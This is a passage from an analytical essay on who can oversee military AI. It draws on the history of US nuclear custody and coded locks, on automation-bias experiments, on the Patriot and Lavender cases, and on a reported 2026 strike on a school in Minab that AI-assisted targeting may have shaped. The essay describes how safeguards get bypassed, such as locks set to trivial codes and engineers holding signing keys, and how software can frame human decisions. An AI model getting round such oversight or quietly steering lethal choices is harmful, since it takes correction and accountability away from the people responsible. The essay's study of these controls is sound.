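Legitimacy comes from the chain of delegation that begins with voters and from what Feaver calls civilians' right to be wrong. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes his point that less expert civilians "are still rightfully in charge". A commander passes this test because the law places them under elected leaders. Brilliance and sound views on targeting are not enough to qualify an engineer.

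An overseer needs knowledge partly because Huntington was right that war takes expertise, and partly because of the mechanic problem. Goldfarb and Lindsay's work divides this requirement in two. Someone has to understand the data and the model, and someone, usually a different person, has to understand the aims of the operation well enough to judge what a prediction is worth.

Civil-military theorists wrote little about time, because the decisions they studied took days or years. So this test comes from the formula, in which a tenfold rise in decisions overwhelmed a review system that had worked, and from the speed of the weapons. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, asks how humans will keep control of a war that machines fight at machine speed. An overseer who cannot act within seconds may still be able to set limits the day before.

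An overseer should be independent because service chiefs seek budgets, as Wood describes, and because civilians have given way to generals in the past. Friend and Weiner (2022) argue that civilian control means little unless civilians routinely make their own choices rather than letting the military dictate them. An official who is formally independent may still rely on the vendor's test results or the army's briefing because they have no other information. An overseer therefore needs a source of information, as well as a salary, that is separate from the vendor and the military.

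The power to enforce is Feaver's main addition to the field, and the easiest to overstate. An agent has little reason to expect punishment from an overseer who has the legal power to punish but never uses it, so a record of past sanctions is better evidence of enforcement power than the text of a directive.

The tests conflict. The people who know a system best usually built it or run it, which compromises their independence, while those with the best democratic credentials are often slow and poorly informed. Most of these weaknesses can be remedied. A ministry can hire engineers, a commander can slow an operation down, and a parliament can pay for its own testing. A lack of legitimacy can't be fixed this way, because skill doesn't give a firm or an officer the right to decide what risks a country will impose on other people. An overseer who fails the legitimacy test may advise or warn, but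 should not make the final decision.

A single verdict on each candidate would also mislead, because the results depend on which decision is being overseen and which power the overseer is using. An inspector who reviews strikes once a month meets the time test for investigating them but not for stopping them. The same inspector may know enough to recognise a skipped check but far too little to judge whether an update has changed how the software scores a warehouse.

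## How authority over nuclear weapons was divided

The United States spent roughly twenty years deciding who should hold which powers over nuclear weapons, and declassified records now document much of the debate. Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) traces that debate through custody, meaning physical possession of the weapons. The book predates Feaver's agency theory by a decade but deals with a similar problem. Officers had to be able to fire the weapons at short notice, and civilians wanted to be sure they would do so only on a valid order.

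### The always/never dilemma

Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, even just after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without such an order. Measures that help with one demand often hurt the other. A bomb in a guarded civilian depot is hard to misuse, but it may not reach the military in time to be used. A bomb on an aircraft at the end of a runway can be used quickly, but a single disturbed pilot might take off with it. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians should control these weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones. Tight control can make a weapon less ready, for instance if officers must wait for a president whom nobody can reach.

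Governments divide authority over nuclear weapons in two broad ways. Under assertive control, political leaders withhold the means of using the weapons from officers until late in a crisis. Under delegative control, officers hold working weapons, and leaders rely on rules, training and trust. According to an article in War on the Rocks, states move back and forth between the two, and Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* warns that some may switch in the middle of a conflict. Britain leans towards delegation. Its submarine crews can fire without a code from London, and each prime minister leaves them a sealed letter of instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The United States started with an extreme form of assertive control.

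### Civilian custody and how it ended

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred fissile material, production plants and finished weapons from the army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The armed forces could receive a weapon only if the president directed the commission to hand it over, so for a few years an officer who wanted to use one without permission would first have had to get it from a civilian. The act also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress, and required the commission to keep it fully informed.

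The armed forces argued that civilian custody of nuclear weapons would delay them in a war and that the people who might have to use the weapons needed to handle them. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, President Truman refused the defence secretary's request for custody. In a paper that September, the National Security Council told the armed forces to prepare for atomic war but left the president to decide whether to use the weapons.

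After that, custody moved to the military in steps. Truman transferred nine bomb cores to the air force in April 1951, during the Korean War, and under President Eisenhower the weapons went out to bases and ships around the world. The stockpile grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960, too many and too widely scattered for a small civilian agency to guard. Early bombs had removable nuclear cores, so a civilian custodian could hold the core while the air force kept the rest. In the late 1950s the weapons laboratories introduced sealed designs with the core built in, which were quicker to use but meant a custodian could no longer hold the core separately. The commission's custody had already meant little for years when President Johnson completed the formal transfer in 1967.

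The sealed bomb is an early case of engineers changing who controls a weapon by changing how it works. They had good military reasons, and the engineer who retuned the warehouse software may have too. But in the nuclear case, presidents knew the weapons were being dispersed and approved it.

### Orders written in advance

Eisenhower also delegated some of the authority to use the weapons. The National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* of 1956 reserved that decision for the president, including any advance authorisation. The first advance instructions covered air defence, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute. Guidelines of May 1957 went further, letting the armed forces use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a stand-in. A draft from that February, *Authorization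 for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), limited commanders to the necessary military targets and the necessary size and number of weapons, and required them to report any use to the president at once. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) showed that Eisenhower approved instructions for the top commanders in late 1959.

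Feaver and Geers explain why a president would authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. An enemy could not then disarm the country by killing its leaders or cutting their communications. Advance authorisation was also lawful, because the commander would be carrying out an order the president had already given. The alternatives looked worse. The constitutional line of succession runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and few of these people would have known the war plans. If command instead passed automatically to the next surviving officer, and communications then failed and came back, several people might each believe they were in charge.

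The main objection to letting a commander act alone is that the commander needs everything required to issue a valid order, and so can also make an unauthorised order look valid to everyone below. Between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders held such authority. General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission in 1957 that if Soviet aircraft massed for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. The guidelines were for emergencies in which nobody could reach the president, so LeMay's plan to strike first on his own reading of the intelligence went beyond them.

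Standing orders can also outlast the reasoning behind them. By 1968, the Furtherance plan provided, under certain conditions, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of them, and responding to a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. The government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of the advance authority in 1976, and the public doesn't know whether any remains.

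### The 1960 inspection and the coded lock

Members of the Joint Committee inspected the weapons in Europe in late 1960, with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, as an adviser. At one base they found allied fighter-bombers on alert, loaded with American nuclear bombs. The main sign of American control was a lone young American sentry with a gun. American law did not allow the government to hand nuclear weapons to another country, and at that base compliance depended on the sentry.

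Records published by the National Security Archive show President Kennedy wondering whether the arrangements for nuclear weapons sent to allies "actually conformed to law". Officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone mentally disturbed might try to fire one. Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit them with locks.

The lock, which became known as a permissive action link (PAL), keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, so a person can possess the bomb without being able to use it. Agnew took the idea to engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. In July 1961, a Pentagon research official thought an electronic version was years away, according to a State Department memo in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later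 wrote up a set of options. On 6 June 1962, Kennedy chose one of them in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces. The order also depended on Congress, because it required extra money for the Atomic Energy Commission.

Nobody in this chain could have got the weapons locked alone. The legislators had a legal right to visit and a reason to be shocked, but they needed Agnew and Sandia, who could design a lock but had no authority to require one. Officers kept asking whether a locked weapon would work in wartime, a fair question that also suited people who disliked the idea. The president settled the matter. The committee's part is the most instructive, because it objected to an arrangement that the commanders in Europe saw every day and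 had got used to. Its members were mostly enthusiasts for nuclear weapons and nuclear power, which probably helped them, as no one could dismiss their complaint as hostility to the programme.

The locks restored some assertive control to political leaders, who could withhold the codes even though the military kept the bombs. But the order covered only the weapons in NATO commands. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still putting off a decision on locks for its long-range Minuteman missiles, as its memo *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed decades later that Strategic Air Command had set the Minuteman launch codes to a row of zeros so that the locks would never delay a launch. The air force has denied this. If Blair was right, the people the locks were meant to restrain had bypassed them by choosing the code. Feaver and Geers point out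 that locks also conflict with advance authorisation, because a commander who may fire when cut off from Washington must already have the code.

### The president alone, and the rules on AI

The president is "the sole authority" for employing nuclear weapons, according to a passage from the Defense Department's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* quoted on the website The Republic of Agora (2025). Advisers brief the president on the likely military results and the diplomatic and legal implications. Officers then check that an order comes from the president, but neither the defence secretary nor Congress has to agree to it.

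*Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls civilian control precarious, even though sole presidential authority looks like as much of it as a country could have, because presidents may defer a good deal to military expertise. Officers prepare the options, and a president with a few minutes to choose may have little chance to ask for different ones. By Kohn's standard, the president makes the final choice but may not have framed the alternatives. Sole authority does well on legitimacy but badly on time, and nobody else has the power to stop a president who is wrong.

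AI could make the framing problem worse, and current rules address it only in part. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 is narrower, declaring that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions. The section is a policy statement and carries no penalty, whereas a Senate committee's 2026 bill would prohibit AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

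Unlike most rules on military AI, Section 1638 names the human who decides, but it protects how the decision is carried out more clearly than the information it is based on. The section also supports using AI in early-warning networks and in planning. Suppose a model wrongly reports a hundred incoming missiles, and a second model ranks the possible responses. The president picks the first one, and officers turn the keys by hand. The principle would be satisfied because humans took every action in the execution, even though software shaped most of what the president knew.

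International commitments are vaguer still. In November 2024, Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the American provision to that shared position. In September 2026 the two legislators behind Section 1638, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, asked President Trump to seek a commitment from Xi on nuclear launches, according to IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026). Two months later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He did not mention nuclear weapons or say which human in the remarks carried by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The locks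 had turned an earlier principle into an operational safeguard, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements now have to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

### What carries over to military AI

Custody is the part of the nuclear system that is hardest to apply to AI. A bomb sits in one place, where a custodian can count it, but a model can run in forty headquarters at once and be copied without anything going missing. The government also owned the nuclear material and the laboratories. Private firms helped run them, and an AT&T subsidiary managed Sandia for decades, but this gave AT&T no say over when a weapon's lock should open. AI vendors build their models largely with their own money, so no government could repeat what Congress did in 1946 without nationalising the industry.

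Software can be set up with a similar lock, so that a version runs only if it carries a digital signature from the official who approved it. With such a lock, the unit in the warehouse case would have kept the old scoring of buildings until somebody signed for the new one. The signature wouldn't prove that the official understood the change. Engineers who hold the signing key could also get round the lock, much as Blair said the air force did, so the key should belong to someone who neither makes the updates nor wants them quickly.

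The "always" side of the dilemma is also weaker for most military AI. Nuclear planners accepted the dangers of delegation because without it they might have lost the ability to retaliate within half an hour. Feaver and Geers applied this reasoning to cyber operations and found the same pressures of speed, surprise and technical difficulty. But they thought the case for advance authorisation was weaker, because the damage was usually survivable and the attacker hard to identify. If the warehouse software shuts itself down, analysts can go back to slower methods, and a real ammunition store will probably still be there the next day. Designers can usually let such a system stop in uncertain cases without serious harm. Missile defence is an exception, and Feaver and Geers's view that defensive uses are easier to authorise in advance seems right there.

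Sole presidential authority works only because the decision almost never arises. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas operators of military AI may approve strikes every day. Military AI therefore needs delegation, and Eisenhower's instructions are a closer model for it than the president's codes. A commander who sets the area, target types and number of attacks for a drone is authorising attacks in advance, as Eisenhower did on a larger scale. LeMay's remark is a reason to check that subordinates understand such an order as intended, and Furtherance is a reason to give it an expiry date.

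The Joint Committee's method needs more adapting. A legislator could see at a glance what was wrong on that runway, but would learn almost nothing from a screen of target scores. Inspectors of military AI need the logs, the version history and an adviser like Agnew who can read them. The nuclear inspectors could judge most safeguards only from exercises, but armed forces use AI every day, so inspectors of AI can compare thousands of real decisions with the instructions that were supposed to govern them.

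## What operators can oversee

When a rule on human control depends on one operator approving each strike, that operator is the last person who can prevent a mistake, but is usually also the most junior person involved and has the least time to think. The operator's position is similar to that of the lone sentry whom American legislators found guarding nuclear bombs in 1960, who had to uphold the law with very little help.

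Operators pass the legitimacy test within narrow limits. They serve under officers who answer to elected leaders, so an operator who rejects a target because it breaks the commander's rules is exercising public authority, but has no authority to change those rules. Independence is their weakest point. The commander who wants the next target also sets the pace and usually influences the operator's career, so a refusal has consequences for the operator, while a wrong approval may have none unless somebody traces it. Operators have little power to enforce, since they can hold back a strike but can't punish anyone or withdraw the software. Whether they have enough knowledge and time depends on the system and the workload, and experiments and three wars provide evidence on both.

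### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is deferring to a machine more than its reliability warrants. It leads people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves more trust than one's own judgment.

Operators' aversion to automated systems can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

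The largest experiment on the subject, conducted in 2022 and reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for only seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered advice, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right.

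Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle of the range, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. But the differences are modest, and switching isn't always a mistake, because the advice was right about half the time. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, on a question with two possible answers, so they were close to guessing and had good reason to take advice.

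Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could work out the right answer from what they saw. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8 percent of the time and civilians 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and skill in the practice rounds.

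The result on aversion is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of trials and civilians in 45 percent. But the 516 cadet trials they count are about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, AI advice in four rounds out of nine), so the 44 percent may include many cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

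The cadets' low rate of automation bias is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how an operator would perform on the two-hundredth target of a night shift. The survey took about twelve minutes, no commander was waiting, and the picture contained the answer. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission. A fielded system would be right far more often than half the time, which may make operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So as targeting software improves, operators may get worse at catching the mistakes it still makes.

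Software can also influence operators before they weigh any advice. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that ranking and filtering do this, but it presents no measurements. In the warehouse case, an operator who reads "ammunition store" above a high score is likely to search the footage for signs of ammunition.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures, in which the system made errors in tracking and in identifying friendly aircraft, and established practice favoured the automatic settings.

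Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, adds detail from John Hawley's study *Patriot Wars*. In the Tornado case, the operator had less than ten seconds. The army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing would fire without a deliberate human step. In the second case, the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, but the change automatically triggered an engagement. Hawley wrote that the director either didn't know this would happen or forgot in the heat of the moment.

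The second shootdown looks more like confusion about the controls than a case of a human ratifying a machine's decision, as the advocacy group treats it. On Hawley's account, the director didn't expect the order to fire anything, so he or she wasn't approving the machine's choice of target. The army had added a human step for safety, and that step set off the launch. A clearer control or more practice with it might have helped, whereas more vigilance about targets might not have.

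### The dispute over Lavender

Israel's armed forces have used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search data on suspected combatants and generate targeting recommendations, as Kahn and colleagues note. Accounts differ on how closely people reviewed its output. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the testimony of six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew about 10 percent of the system's identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

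Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds is probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they say Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They discuss this only in a footnote. Both accounts could be partly true, because a commander who accepts a lower level of confidence gets a longer list, which leaves less time for each name.

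If the officer's account is accurate, the check was nearly useless. About 100 of every 1,000 people marked would be marked by mistake, and confirming that someone is male would remove only the women among those 100. If Kahn and colleagues are right, higher-ranking people had decided how many errors to accept. Either way, the operator could have done little about the error rate.

### The school in Minab

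On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. Just Security reports that munitions experts found the fragments consistent with the Tomahawk, a cruise missile only the United States is known to operate in this war. It adds that a preliminary US military inquiry reportedly blamed outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Airwars, the United States had said only, as of June, that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

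The school building had once been inside that base. A wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016, and by 2026 the school had its own website, according to Air Force Times.

It is less certain whether AI helped select the school. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, its main targeting software, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. This establishes that Maven was used in the campaign, but not that it was used in this strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, relays Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal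 review. Officials involved in the review listed overreliance on AI among the causes of the strike, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts.

The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* disagree, as its title indicates. The role of Claude, an Anthropic language model that worked with Maven, is also unclear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* refers to reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this, but in October advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth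 Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person can make a final decision without being able to check it.

The accounts agree much more closely on the old data. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed and the military's systems weren't connected to one another. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a more serious allegation from three CNN sources, who said the targeting platform carried repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency". If this is true, it isn't clear whether an operator in a hurry or a superior who wanted the list finished ignored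 the alerts.

The error may have begun in data that people had failed to update, and a fast, software-assisted process may then have carried it through to a strike. If so, the practical question is whether anyone who handled the target had both the information and the time to notice the school, and it makes little sense to ask whether humans or AI caused the deaths.

### How much checking fits into a day

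American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 proposed targets in one day. The staff time is simple arithmetic, but the table's last column is a rough estimate of what a competent operator could check.

| Time per target | Staff time for 1,000 targets | What an operator could check |
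|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1.4 hours | Whether the screen shows a warning |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | Whether the image, location and description seem to match |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | How old the intelligence is, what notes are on file, whether a recent image differs from an old one |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | Whether a second source agrees, what an image specialist thinks, who seems to use the building |

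At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve 1,000 targets in a single shift. At five minutes per target, the job would take eleven people working eight hours each without a break, which is a small number for a force that can carry out 1,000 strikes in a day. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff. Armed forces could reassign a small part of the staff they save to checking targets. Giving operators only 20 seconds per target is mostly a choice about staffing and tempo, not a requirement of the technology.

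Much of the work can also happen before a war, because planners often list fixed targets, such as naval bases, months or years ahead. Spread over the 30 days before the first strike, five-minute reviews of 1,000 fixed targets would take less than three staff-hours a day. Someone would still need to check for recent changes on the day of the strike. In practice, the workload grew just before the war, when planners added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

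Five minutes of review might have been enough to raise doubts about the target at Minab, since satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and there was public information about the school. But Semafor points out that reviewers who had only outdated information and didn't compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the target. Extra review time is of little use to an operator who sees only an old image.

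Reviewers can spend more time on some targets than on others. If the software flags 100 of the 1,000 because the intelligence is old or civilians live nearby, they could spend an hour on each of those and five minutes on each of the rest. That comes to 175 staff-hours, or 22 people for a shift, compared with 125 people if every target got an hour.

Even a thorough review wouldn't show an operator whether the strikes serve any purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". An operator who sees one building at a time would struggle to notice this.

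### Remedies and their limits

Training probably helps, although the West Point study can't prove it, because cadets differ from other young people in more than their training. Teaching operators a general distrust of the machine would be a mistake. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Operators need to learn where their particular system fails and what its controls do in each mode, as in the case of a Patriot crew that needed to know that "ready" could cause the system to fire.

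Another remedy is to show operators how reliable the software is. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in training. Civilians changed theirs about equally often, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. So people with the right background do use such information. But the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a description unrelated to its accuracy. A vendor's inflated claim could mislead careful operators in the same way.

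A confidence score also depends on the data behind it. Software could report 95 percent confidence that a building is part of a base because it was part of the base in 2012. The screen should show the age of the evidence next to the score. But if CNN's sources are right about the ignored alerts, a warning alone isn't enough. The software could hold back any target with old intelligence until someone re-verifies it or signs a waiver in their own name.

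A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers see the same information. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Ten contain errors that a reviewer could spot, such as coordinates that don't match the image, and ten rest on old data that looks fine. If a reviewer misses 30 percent of the visible errors and all of the others, 13 wrong targets get through. A second, independent reviewer with the same information reduces this to about 11, for another 83 hours of work. If the second reviewer has fresh images and also catches 70 percent of the errors from old data, about four get through. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the second reviewer should work from a different source.

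That reviewer could be a machine. *Targeting Overhaul* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that after Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software can compare thousands of old and new images without fatigue, and it might well have found the wall. It would be much less useful if it relied on the same outdated database, and operators may be less vigilant when two systems agree than when they have only one.

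Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would exclude defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven. Part of the evidence is a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp a traffic scene, which is a different task from recognising a school from above. The group presents five seconds as a bare minimum that doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight, and says that at ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot cases, the distinction between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless.

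The rule would probably have changed none of the three cases. The proposal would exclude defensive systems like Patriot. Lavender and Maven recommend targets for people to approve, so they don't engage targets autonomously, and even the alleged 20 seconds is four times the five-second minimum. The proposal's main benefit would be to make full autonomy an exception that somebody has to justify, which is worth having for a drone that hunts vehicles. But commanders might come to treat five seconds as the normal time for a decision, and legislators would have to specify whether the window applies to each target or to a whole batch.

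### Powers to keep and burdens to share

Operators should keep three powers. The first is to reject a target without asking permission. A superior may overrule them, but the log should then record the decision under the superior's name. Most wrong rejections only cause a delay. But a missile-defence crew that wrongly rejects a warning may not get another chance to intercept the missile, so these crews need narrower grounds for refusing.

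Operators should also be able to stop an attack that is under way, as long as the weapon can still receive the order, because an operator may be the only person watching when, for example, a bus pulls up beside the target. Having the authority to stop attacks doesn't entitle operators to start ones that the commander's limits rule out.

The third power is to report problems to someone outside the unit. An operator may be the first to notice that the software has begun to mark schools as barracks, but if the operator tells only the commander who set the pace, the commander may not pass it on. An inspector or test office with access to other units' logs could check whether the software is making the same mistake elsewhere.

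Operators can't be solely responsible for the age of the data, the number of errors a country accepts, the effects of an update or the speed of the work. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Approval can even make things worse if it leads everyone more senior to assume that somebody has checked. It is reasonable to punish an operator who skips a check they had the time and means to make, but punishing one for missing a wall that wasn't in the photograph would only protect whoever supplied the photograph.

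In particular, someone other than the operators has to set their workload. Four reviewers working eight hours each can spend five minutes on each of 384 targets. If the software proposes 1,000, a commander has to find more reviewers or accept a shorter list, because the operators can only fall behind or stop checking. Tests with planted errors can show how much time a review needs.

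## What commanders can oversee

Commanders set operators' workload, along with other limits that operators work within. They also decide whether a unit uses a system, where and for how long it does so, what kinds of target it may attack, who may approve a strike, and when to suspend use. With an autonomous weapon, most human judgment about an attack goes into these decisions, and Just Security argues that they can matter more than last-minute interventions.

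### The limits for one mission

Suppose a brigade commander expects enemy tanks to cross a river valley overnight and has twelve drones that search an area for armoured vehicles and attack them. The commander must first choose between the drones and artillery, and asks whether testers tried the drones in similar terrain. Refusing to use them isn't always the cautious choice. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that a commander who prefers a familiar but less discriminating method to a more precise, tightly constrained AI system accepts avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety.

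Commanders can also oversee a mission's area and duration. Suppose tests found that the drones mistake one civilian truck in 200 for an armoured vehicle. By day, 30 trucks an hour use the valley road, so a six-hour mission would expose 180 trucks and lead to an average of 0.9 mistaken attacks. Between two and four in the morning, only five trucks an hour pass, so a mission in those two hours would expose ten trucks and lead to an average of 0.05 mistaken attacks, or about one in every twenty missions. If the error rate from the tests also holds in this valley at night, the commander can reduce the average number of mistaken attacks per mission by a factor of 18 without changing the software.

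The commander then removes light armoured cars from the target types because they look most like trucks, and launches only eight drones, which caps the number of attacks at eight. Some enemy vehicles will probably get through as a result.

Rules of engagement, the orders from higher authority on when and how units may use force, set the outer boundary. Commanders can generally tighten these rules but need permission to loosen them. If the rules forbid attacks within 500 metres of a village, the commander might extend that distance to 700 metres in case jamming disrupts the drones' navigation.

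The order also has to specify who can make each decision. A battalion commander may launch the drones within the two-hour window, but only the brigade commander may extend it. Finally, the order lists events that suspend the mission, such as a confirmed mistaken attack, civilians on the road, or a software change since the last test. When a patrol reports at 2.40 that buses are leaving the village, the duty officer can recall the drones at once, without having to decide alone whether attacking the tanks justifies the risk to people on the buses.

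### Liability for errors nobody foresaw

Commanders answer for what happens under them by two standards, one criminal and one professional. The criminal standard, command responsibility, broadly makes commanders liable for war crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is the wording in the statute of the International Criminal Court. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I instead covers commanders who had information that should have alerted them to the crimes. The United States has joined neither treaty, but it has applied the doctrine since 1945, when an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control his troops in the Philippines.

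The doctrine of command responsibility fits AI badly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A drone that mistakes a truck for a tank commits no crime, and an operator who launched it in good faith probably hasn't either. A commander can also be directly guilty, for instance by launching an attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, but an honest mistake is rarely a crime.

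In the warehouse case, the commander didn't know about the vendor's update. If nothing had hinted at a problem, a criminal court would almost certainly acquit. But if operators had reported two days earlier that the software was listing bakeries as ammunition stores, and the commander had let the strikes continue, a prosecutor would have a much stronger case, at least in a court that accepts recklessness as enough for guilt.

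A commander who arranges never to receive such reports is harder to hold liable. In 2001, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Čelebići case that failing to seek out information doesn't by itself make a superior liable under this doctrine. A "should have known" standard may require more, but a commander still has some legal reason to prefer ignorance. Automatically sending error reports to the commander, and recording when they arrive, would remove much of that reason.

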